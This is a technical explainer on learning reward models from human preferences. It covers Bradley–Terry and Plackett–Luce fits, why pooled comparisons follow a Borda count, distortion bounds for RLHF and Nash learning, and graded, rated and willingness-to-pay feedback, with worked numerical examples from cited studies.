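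A developer can also choose pairs as training goes on. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare choosing pairs at random with always including an answer that the current model is likely to give. For $m$ possible answers, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with $m(m-1)/2$ for random pairs and with $m-1$ for the second method. With 100 answers, these factors are 4,950 and 99. The second method needs fewer comparisons because it doesn't ask about pairs of answers that the model would never give.

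### Rankings

An annotator who ranks four answers reads four texts and settles six comparisons. Judging the six pairs separately would mean reading twelve texts. But the six results of a ranking aren't independent, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, compared with up to 6 bits for six separate comparisons.

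The usual formula for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. The chance of picking answer $i$ from a set is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the answers still available. If three answers have values 2, 1 and 0, an annotator puts the best one first with probability 0.67 and then gets the other two in order with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct 49% of the time.

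A developer can train on the full ranking with this formula, or split it into pairs and use Bradley–Terry. If all annotators have the same values, both approaches recover the same scores from unlimited data. If their values differ, splitting the ranking can lose information that no number of additional pairs will restore.

### When 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B

So far we have assumed that one reward function describes everybody. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 10 points. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points.

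If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry wrongly puts A ahead by 0.41, just as it did with the evaluators who often overlooked a benefit. The learner would receive the same data if the 40% preferred B by only 1 point, and A would then be better on average.

Logistic errors, which let a learner recover gaps from one person's repeated choices, help less when the choices come from different people:

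| Preference of the 60% | Preference of the 40% | Errors | A's share of wins | Fitted gap | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A by 1 | B by 10 | none | 60% | A ahead by 0.41 | B ahead by 3.4 |
| A by 1 | B by 1 | none | 60% | A ahead by 0.41 | A ahead by 0.2 |
| A by 1 | B by 10 | logistic | 44% | B ahead by 0.25 | B ahead by 3.4 |
| A by 2 | B by 10 | logistic | 53% | A ahead by 0.11 | B ahead by 2.8 |

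In the third row, the learner gets the order right because people with a slight preference make more mistakes. Only 73% of the A supporters choose A, while almost all the B supporters choose B. The fitted gap is still far too small. In the fourth row, the A supporters care a little more and choose A 88% of the time, which is enough to put A ahead again. The B supporters already choose B almost every time, so B's share of the wins would hardly change even if they preferred it by 1,000 points.

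*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, but a minority of customers may be unable to afford college without it. Most comparisons go against answers that mention the grant, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

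### Why the fitted scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. Here, the hidden context is who made each comparison. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward function fitted to such data ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options. They assume that data is unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to appear, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

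As in the worked fit, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the answer people chose most often across all its opponents gets the highest score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization (DPO) also follows the Borda count.

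The Borda count can favour a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose the example has a third answer, C, and 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A, with nobody making mistakes. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which averages 70% over both opponents. The fitted scores put B 0.31 above A, although most people prefer A to every alternative.

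Whether B should score higher depends on how much people care, which the fit doesn't take into account. If the 60% would gain ten points from A and the 40% would gain one from B, A is better both on average and by majority vote, but B still gets the higher score.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If comparisons of A with B are ten times as common as the other two kinds, the fitted scores put A 0.31 above B instead. Nothing about the annotators has changed, and collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't alter the result.

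Under a Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B would lose most of its comparisons with C, and A would come first. This is probably a minor concern with paid annotators who never see the trained model, but it is more serious when organised groups of users can influence a product they care about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put answers in the same order as their average values when people's deviations from the average are independent from answer to answer and follow the same distribution for every answer. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Ordinary differences in taste about wording may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant answer doesn't meet them, because people's views of it vary far more than their views of most answers. In general, no method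 can guarantee the right order, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

They also tested a partial remedy, a distributional method that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that something the learner can't see affects people's choices. In Anthropic's data, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the reward model was trained without that information. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The best version of the distributional method did so for 13% when the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic score from the low end of each range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

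This makes the learner more cautious about controversial answers, but it doesn't show who is right. A pessimistic score would probably also count against the Pell Grant answer, since most customers dislike it and a few need it.

Using average value as the goal can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A Borda count limits anyone's influence on a comparison to one vote, however strongly they feel or claim to feel.

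### What a third option reveals

A developer might want to know how preferences vary in the population, to train several chatbots or find a compromise. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the developer cannot learn this from one comparison per person, even with infinitely many people, but can if each person picks the best of three.

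Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones equally strongly. If a short answer beats a long one with probability $P$ in the first group, it does so with probability $1-P$ in the second. The average is 50% for any pair of answers, so the data would look the same if no user cared about length.

An uneven split is just as ambiguous. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones equally strongly, the pooled choices are the same as if 20% liked short answers and 80% didn't care. A developer would want to offer two versions of the chatbot to the first population but would need only one for the second.

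A third option breaks the symmetry. Give users a short, a medium and a long answer, and suppose those who like short answers value them at 2, 0 and −2, while those who like long answers have the opposite values. The Plackett–Luce formula predicts these first choices:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like short answers | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Users who like long answers | 2% | 12% | 87% |
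| Half of each, pooled | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Users with no opinion | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two groups disagree about the short and long answers, but both rarely choose the medium one, so their opposite preferences no longer cancel out. The developer needs only the first choice, not a full ranking.

This works only if the developer keeps each person's choice among the three answers intact. Splitting the rankings into pairs and pooling them loses the information, because every pair in this example comes out at 50% again.

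The proof relies on a theorem from economics with several assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and only the weights differ between people.
- People's errors follow the Plackett–Luce formula.
- The weights don't include too many extreme values. Most common distributions, including the bell curve, satisfy this.
- The features vary continuously over some range around zero, in every direction.
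- People's weights are unrelated to the questions and answers they see.

Paid annotators can satisfy the last assumption if the developer assigns their questions at random, but ordinary users can't because they choose their own questions. Programmers, for example, ask about code and may also prefer shorter answers. The first two assumptions are also hard to satisfy. A user who cares very little can make the same choices as one who cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

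Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice from either two or three phrases describing a personality. The learner estimated how likely each user was to belong to each type, trained a separate language model for each type on the users weighted by those estimates, then revised the estimates and repeated. With three phrases, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted its preferences correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% compared with 63%.

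Models trained with the true personalities reached 71% to 77%, so most of the possible improvement was not achieved. A third option makes the mix of preferences identifiable, but a learner may still need a lot of data to find it.

Another solution is to ask each person for many comparisons. The learner can then estimate each person's weights separately, but it needs at least as many varied comparisons per person as there are features. It can need fewer from each person if people perceive the items in similar ways. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that everyone has a different ideal item but judges similarity between items by the same measure, which the learner also has to find. With ten features, a single user would have to answer at least 65 questions, but 11 each can be enough for a group of 55 users. These figures assume that people report exactly how much closer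 one item is to their ideal than another, so learning from real choices would take more questions. Neural reward models use far more than ten features, so most users would not have the patience for this approach unless the developer can summarise tastes in a few dimensions.

### How bad pooled comparisons can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value a training method can lose by pooling comparisons from different people. It defines the method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the value they could have had. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so the loss comes from the format and the method rather than a shortage of data.

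Each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. They choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a parameter $\beta$ that describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is log 99, or about 4.6. When $\beta$ is small, choice frequencies change almost linearly with the gap in value, so pooling people's choices gives almost the right average values. When $\beta$ is large, people choose consistently even between answers they value almost equally, so a slight preference counts for nearly as much as a strong one.

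If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a population like this one, for $\beta$ = 4.6. About 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits people's choices 50–50, so the data contain no clue to which answer is special. Yet its average value is 0.023, and every other answer's is just under 0.01.

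Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It searches for a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix the model could produce, rather than giving each answer a score. In the three-answer example it would choose A, which beats both B and C, regardless of how often each pair appeared in the data.

RLHF, which follows the Borda count, has weaker guarantees. If training can change the model freely, its distortion is at most the square of the Nash figure:

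| $\beta$ | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Nash learning | RLHF, free to change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | at most 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | at most 25 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that, for large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the Nash figure. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

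In practice, developers keep the trained model close to its starting point. The Nash guarantee still holds under this constraint, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose most people love answer X, mildly like Y and see no value in Z, while a tiny minority values only Z. Annotators nearly always see Y and Z paired with X. Because of the minority, Z beats X slightly more often than Y does, so Z gets a higher score than Y. This does no harm if the model can learn to give X. But if the starting model almost never gives X and the trained model must stay close to it, the choice is between Y and Z, and RLHF trains the model to give Z. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can have no limit.

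This example requires a large mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the model's own answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine this mismatch for a version of RLHF that limits how large the scores can get. They reach a more favorable conclusion, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their title.

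A worst-case bound is a poor guide to the loss on ordinary data, where people often agree about the best answer. Brodkey and colleagues estimated the distortion for real tastes, using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They divided the people into overlapping groups and measured the distortion for the group that fared worst. With Nash learning, it averaged 1.28, a loss of 22%. Their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced it to 1.08, a loss of 7%. They also proved that the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share the same favourite, provided the model can choose it. Coffee is a mild test, though, because people lose little when they get one they dislike.

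The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Dividing the values in the fourth row of the 60/40 table by ten makes $\beta$ 10. The 60% then value A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins most comparisons, so RLHF and Nash learning both choose it if these are the only two answers. Its average value is 0.12, against 0.40 for B, a ratio of 3.3. If the 60% instead valued A at 1 and B at 0.8, everyone would make the same choices and the average loss from choosing A would still be 0.28, but the ratio would be only 1.5.

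The limit that applies to every method assumes one comparison per person. With two or more, a method could use patterns in each person's choices and might do better. RLHF and Nash learning can't use these patterns, because both pool the comparisons without tracking who made them.

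## Collecting ratings and strengths of preference

When 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, simple comparisons don't show which group cares more. Developers can try to find out by asking people how much better one answer is than the other. They can ask in three ways, each of which produces a number, but the number measures value only under certain conditions.

### Three ways to ask how much

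A rating scores a single answer, for example from one to five stars. In a graded comparison, the annotator says which of two answers is better, and whether it is slightly or much better. A willingness-to-pay question asks for the most the annotator would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that five stars need not be worth five times as much as one star. Stars put answers in order, but they don't show how far apart the answers are in value or where zero lies. We can choose between models without knowing where zero lies, but unequal steps between stars can seriously mislead us. Suppose an annotator in the painkiller example gives the correct answer five stars, the misspelled one four and the dangerous one one star. A chatbot that gives the dangerous dose 5% of the time and the correct answer otherwise averages 4.8 stars, while one that always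 misspells a word averages 4. Their true average values are 5.5 and 9, so the dangerous chatbot gets the higher rating despite being worse. The annotator made no mistake, but couldn't rate the dangerous answer below one star.

Averaging ratings requires every step on the scale to be worth the same amount, from one end to the other, for every question and every rater.

Graded comparisons require weaker assumptions than ratings, because a rater's personal strictness cancels out, as it does in any comparison. But "much better" still has to start at the same gap in value on every question, and it has no upper limit. The correct answer is 90 points better than the dangerous one, but an annotator could only give that gap the same label as a gap of 15.

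Sums of money have no maximum. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first is worth five times as much to them, provided that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever answers they get. Economists call this assumption quasi-linear utility, and it is reasonable for small sums. Combining several people's sums also requires a dollar to be worth the same to each person, or some way to rescale the sums. People also have to know how much a chatbot's answer is worth to them, often when someone else asked the question.

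### How many levels people can use

Psychologists usually judge a scale by its reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) tested ten formats of a career-interest questionnaire on 3,434 junior high school students. The formats ranged from a five-point scale to a line that students could mark anywhere. Reliability generally rose with the number of levels, but the gains began to shrink at about seven or eight levels. The 101-point scale and the continuous line were the most reliable.

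Beyond seven levels, some older studies found that reliability levels off or falls, while others found that it keeps rising slowly. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to researchers who cut continuous answers into categories before analysing them, which discards some of the detail they were trying to measure. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential review by Cox, which concluded that two or three options are too few, that more than nine aren't worthwhile, and that no single number is best in every situation.

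Reliability can also make a long scale look better than it is. Some people favour the extremes and others stay near the middle, and because they do so consistently, their habits look like real differences. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that such habits account for up to 25% of the variation in scores, and an earlier finding that they contributed more on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. To infer something about the item rather than the rater, a learner has to treat this variation as error.

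Adding an option to a rating scale can make the average less accurate, even when raters make no mistakes. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) gives an example in which half of all opinions lie at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 and half at 60, so the true average is 45. With two options, people at 30 choose the lower half and people at 60 the upper half. Scoring each half at its midpoint, 25 or 75, gives an average of 50, which is 5 too high. With three options, the midpoints are about 17, 50 and 83, and the average is 33, which is almost 12 too low. In the paper's simulations, more options usually reduced the error, but exceptions were surprisingly common.

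These studies mostly concern people describing themselves. An annotator who reads an unfamiliar answer once may not be able to use as many levels, so five to nine levels is a sensible starting point.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Once annotators have graded their comparisons, the developer needs a training formula that uses the grades. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Plain Bradley–Terry training has a loss of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for each comparison. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to change it:

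$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{weight: } -w\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$\text{soft label: } -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". NVIDIA used weights of 3, 2 and 1. Soft labels treat each grade as a probability, for instance 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. The loss is smallest when the reward model predicts that probability, so each grade sets a target gap between the scores, in this case 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

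These formulas look like variations on one idea, but they can disagree about which answer is better. Take the population in which 60% prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 10, so that B is better by 3.4 points on average. Suppose the larger group always reports "slightly better" and the smaller one "significantly better". With unlimited data, the formulas give these results:

| Formula | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" | Fitted gap |
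|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | – | – | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Margin | 1 | 3 | A ahead by 0.40 |
| Weight | 1 | 3 | B ahead by 0.69 |
| Soft label | 75% | 95% | B ahead by 0.12 |

The margin makes almost no difference because it can't increase a single judgement's effect on the scores beyond a fixed maximum. Even an unlimited margin for the smaller group would leave A ahead by 0.31. A weight of 3 counts each strong preference three times, which is enough to reverse the result here. It wouldn't be enough if only 20% of people preferred B by 10 points, although B would still be better on average.

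### Learning where the grades begin

A developer can estimate such numbers from the data instead of choosing them by hand. Ordinal regression, a standard method in statistics, assumes that the annotator perceives the gap in value with some logistic error and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. The learner fits the boundaries between the ranges, called cut-points, together with the reward model.

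Suppose the cut-points are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Annotators then give these grades to a pair in which A is better than B by 1 point or by 3:

| Grade | A better by 1 | A better by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 27% | 73% |
| A slightly better | 35% | 19% |
| Tie | 20% | 5% |
| B slightly better | 14% | 2% |
| B much better | 5% | 1% |

When the gap grows from 1 to 3, annotators favour A more often, and the share of those favouring A who choose the stronger grade rises from 43% to 79%. The learner can use both changes to estimate the gap. But it can hardly tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 90, because practically everyone reports "much better" at both. The method also assumes that everyone uses the same cut-points on every question.

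Afsharrad and colleagues found that once the reward model puts every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further, so training would push them up forever. They prevent this with a penalty on large cut-points. In their most successful version, they also make the cut-points symmetric, so that "A much better" and "B much better" begin at gaps of the same size.

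The tests covered reward models trained from three language models on two NVIDIA datasets with seven grades, and scored on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, so its advantage over margins, weights and soft labels was real but inconsistent. For example, when the language model Zephyr was trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the symmetric version scored 76.8% on RewardBench, while soft labels scored 80.7%.

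Because these benchmarks test only the order of answers, the researchers also tested how well the reward model predicts the grades themselves. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained by the other methods, with cut-points fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. For anyone who wants cardinal information, this result is more relevant than the benchmark results, because it shows that the method learned something about strength of preference that the others missed.

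Two of their other findings need more careful interpretation. When the ordinal reward model ranked a benchmark pair wrongly, it did so by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. Part of that difference may be a change of scale, because the penalty on cut-points also keeps the scores small. When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, the benchmark results hardly changed. They attribute this to the cut-points absorbing the shift, but it could equally mean that the benchmark is insensitive to grades.

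### Why finer labels reduce noise

Grades can help even a developer who cares only about the order of the answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each grade as a report of what share of people would prefer an answer. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. Individual annotators can misjudge the share, but the theory assumes that their labels average out to the true value.

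Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With two options, an annotator reports 1 (for A) with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With a third option, a tie that counts as 0.5, annotators could reach the same average by reporting 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. With five options, they could report 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest. All three sets of labels average 0.8, but their variances are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01.

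Soft-label training depends only on the average label for each pair, so with unlimited data all three formats would produce the same reward model. With limited data, the finer labels give the model less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, adding levels to a binary format never increases Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

To test the theory, they used an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters in place of the annotators and drew labels from its predictions. They then trained two much smaller reward models on labels of each kind:

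| Labels | Llama, new pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, new pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The format made little difference on new pairs from the same dataset as the training data. On RewardBench, which contains different kinds of questions, three levels were about 3.5 percentage points better than two, and the fourth and fifth levels added less than one point. Because the researchers drew the labels so that they would have the right average, the experiment shows what finer labels can do when annotators are unbiased, but it doesn't show that real annotators are unbiased.

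They also varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Including some ties helped on new pairs, where the Gemma model's accuracy rose from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were tied. Results on RewardBench showed no clear pattern. Training only on ties failed because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score. In moderation, ties are useful because a learner can infer from them which differences don't matter. Developers often discard tied pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded every pair with a lower grade.

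The learner cannot infer the size of a difference in value from any of this, because the grade measures agreement. An annotator who follows the suggested instructions should give the strongest label both to correcting an obvious spelling mistake and to removing a lethal dose. A developer who wants to know how much an improvement matters needs different instructions.

### Combining several people's ratings

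Ratings on a finer scale can also show how divided people are. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. The two would look the same if people could only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. On a finer scale, ratings of the abortion policy might cluster at both ends and ratings of the traffic policy near the middle.

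The researchers asked how many raters it takes to estimate such a distribution. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict the distribution for the other 19. One method took the average distribution of the sample and pulled it towards the typical distribution for all questions. The other was a small neural network that learned from past questions how each rater's answers relate to the second group's.

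On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer raters than averaging to reach the same accuracy. It needed 44% fewer on a five-point scale, but on a binary scale it needed about 17 raters compared with 18 for averaging. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging levels of the 11-point answers, so the comparison doesn't show how people's answers might change if they were given fewer options.

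Averaging discards some of the detail in a long scale. It estimates how many people in the population would give a 3 or lower from how many in the sample did, regardless of whether the others gave a 4 or an 11. The network can use those exact ratings. For instance, if a usually harsh rater gives a 9, other people's ratings are probably high too. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains no such detail, so the network has no advantage over averaging for those ratings.

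Kagrecha and colleagues argue that developers of language models could save money this way, since most already collect graded judgements. With measures of accuracy closer to those used in RLHF, the network needed 29% fewer raters on the five-point scale. Having 20 people rate each of 10,000 items would take 200,000 ratings. With the network, a developer would need 160,000, or 14 for each item plus another 20 on each of 1,000 items to train the network.

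That 20% saving depends on the same people rating every item, so that the network can learn their habits. In large projects each annotator sees only a small share of the items, and preference datasets usually have one judgement per pair, so there is nothing to aggregate. The method is better suited to small panels of regular raters, especially on divisive subjects where developers want many opinions on each item.

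### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, and they propose asking labellers for their willingness to pay. Their labellers saw two answers to a question, ranked them, and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the other. The learner then uses least squares to fit scores whose differences match these amounts as closely as possible. If the conditions on money hold and the data cover every pair, this always finds the best available model.

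Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs from public chatbot data. They said informally that entering a sum added only 6–10% to the time for each pair, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. In one pair with a high value (6.34 after rescaling), the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the better one was more formal and informative.

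Their clearest experiment used pairs of hypothetical models that differed in their answers to just three questions, so that people could judge each choice directly. Labellers compared the answers to each question, entered their sums, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 90.3% of 401 cases, training on the sums chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other. DPO, which used only the plain comparisons, did so in 83.3% of cases.

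Asking about the sizes of the gaps changed which model was chosen in only 48 cases. The sums led to an acceptable choice in 44 of these and plain comparisons in 16, which implies that the labeller was indifferent in 12. In the other 36, the sums were right 32 times and the comparisons 4 times.

This is good evidence that the sums mean something and that people's values for separate improvements roughly add up, as the theory requires. It is less informative about how well the method would work for a real chatbot. The labellers chose between the models just after putting a price on each difference, so some may have added up their own figures. The researchers also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

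They next trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on simulated preferences, using a reward model's exact scores as the sums. Training on these scores raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, so sums could be worth collecting even if they cost several times as much as comparisons. But the simulated sums contained no errors, so these results are close to the best the method could achieve.

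With the labellers' real sums, the results were mixed:

| Measure | Plain comparisons | Sums of money |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

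The theory predicts this pattern. Training on sums improved results where the difference mattered more and lowered them by 11 percentage points on style. Whitfill and Slocum regard that as the right trade, and it would be if labellers put low sums on style, though a developer whose users care about tone might disagree.

Most of these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the table includes no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on how close the researchers kept the trained model to its starting point. At one setting, the model favoured the preferred answer in 50% of pairs with comparisons and 65% with sums. At another, it did so in 34% of pairs with both. Sums did better on the weighted measures at all three settings tried, which is some evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

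### Five labellers and hypothetical money

Five people is a small group for a dataset meant to represent what improvements are worth. Each training pair had a sum from only one of them, so the learner can't average out an odd judgement. Several labellers judged a small separate set, and their answers were consistent with each other about 67% of the time, which is in the usual range for such work.

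The labellers did not have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, and uniform exaggeration would do no harm, since doubling every amount would leave the relative sizes the same. The relative sizes would be distorted if people exaggerated more for dramatic faults than for dull ones, or if they entered round numbers without much thought. The dataset also mixes two kinds of question, since some labellers expressed improvements as multiples of a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

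To put the labellers on a common scale, the researchers divided each labeller's sums by their standard deviation. This doesn't affect which model is best when there is only one labeller, but with several it determines how much each one counts. Someone who thinks most differences between answers are trivial gets the same spread of values as someone who thinks they are serious.

Rare, very large sums make this worse. Suppose one labeller values 5,000 ordinary improvements at about $1 each and the removal of one dangerous answer at $1,000. The standard deviation is then about $14, and dividing by it shrinks each ordinary improvement to 0.07. A colleague who never saw a dangerous answer might have a standard deviation of $1, so the same improvements would count about 14 times as much. The developer would have a better basis for rescaling if all the labellers priced a few of the same improvements.

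Whitfill and Slocum also take the distribution of the sums as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. That argument is weak because the model's logistic assumption applies only to people's errors about a given pair. It doesn't apply to how the gaps vary from pair to pair, which depends on the answers the developer chose to compare.

### When counting wins beats adding up grades

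Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: a learner can rank items more accurately if it throws the grades away. In their model, an annotator reports a grade $k$ from 1 to $K$ for one item or from −1 to −$K$ for the other, without ties. If the first item is better by $\gamma$, the probabilities are

$$P(Y=k) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\phi(\gamma)+\psi(k)} & \text{if } k > 0 \\ e^{-\phi(\gamma)+\psi(|k|)} & \text{if } k < 0 \end{cases}$$

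where $\phi$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ describes how common each grade is. They compare two ways of ranking the items. One adds up the grades each item received, and the other counts only wins and losses. They prove that with enough comparisons, counting wins makes fewer mistakes, and that its error becomes a vanishing fraction of the other's as the data grow.

The result follows from how the model treats grades. Among the annotators who prefer the first item, the term $\phi(\gamma)$ is the same for every grade and cancels:

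$$P(Y=k \mid Y>0) = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\psi(j)}}$$

The gap $\gamma$ has disappeared, so once an annotator has picked a side, the strength they report doesn't depend on how much better the item is. The grade is pure noise, and adding it to the totals can only do harm.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the better item, and each assigns their preference a strength of 1 or 3 at random. With 100 comparisons, counting wins ranks the pair wrongly about 2% of the time, while adding up the strengths for each item ranks it wrongly about 3.5% of the time. Adding up strengths takes about a quarter more comparisons to be as accurate as counting wins.

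Xu and colleagues motivate their model with data on basketball scores, film ratings and ratings of chatbot answers, in which large differences are rarer than small ones. But this doesn't imply that the size of a difference is unrelated to the underlying gap in quality. If their model were true of basketball, the best team's average winning margin would be no larger against the worst team than against its closest rival.

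If grades do depend on the gap, they can help even a learner that just adds them up. With the cut-points in the earlier table and a gap of 1, scoring the grades from −2 to 2 and adding them takes about 5% fewer comparisons than counting wins and losses. A developer who only needs a ranking therefore loses little by dropping the grades, and dropping them helps if annotators use them carelessly.

The theorem also is not evidence against more careful uses of grades. A learner that fitted Xu and colleagues' own model to the data would find that the grades carry no information about the gap and ignore them. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the average label matches the true share of people who prefer the answer, which lets them prove that finer labels never hurt. Which result applies depends on how a developer's annotators behave.

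In a test with real film ratings, Xu and colleagues took pairs of popular films that many of the same people had rated. They used 70% of the viewers' comparisons to decide which film was better, then checked how many of the remaining comparisons favoured it. Counting wins did significantly better than adding up the differences in stars. But the test favours counting wins, because its target is the film that most viewers prefer. Suppose 60% of viewers rate the first film one star higher than the second, and 40% rate the second four stars higher than the first. The first film wins most comparisons, but the second has the higher average rating. Adding up the differences would pick the second film, which the test would score as the worse choice.

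A developer can check whether grades are noise by having two annotators grade the same pairs independently. If the grades are not noise, then among the pairs where both annotators prefer the same answer, their strong grades should coincide more often than chance would predict. In Xu and colleagues' model, they would coincide no more often than chance.

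## Collecting written critiques

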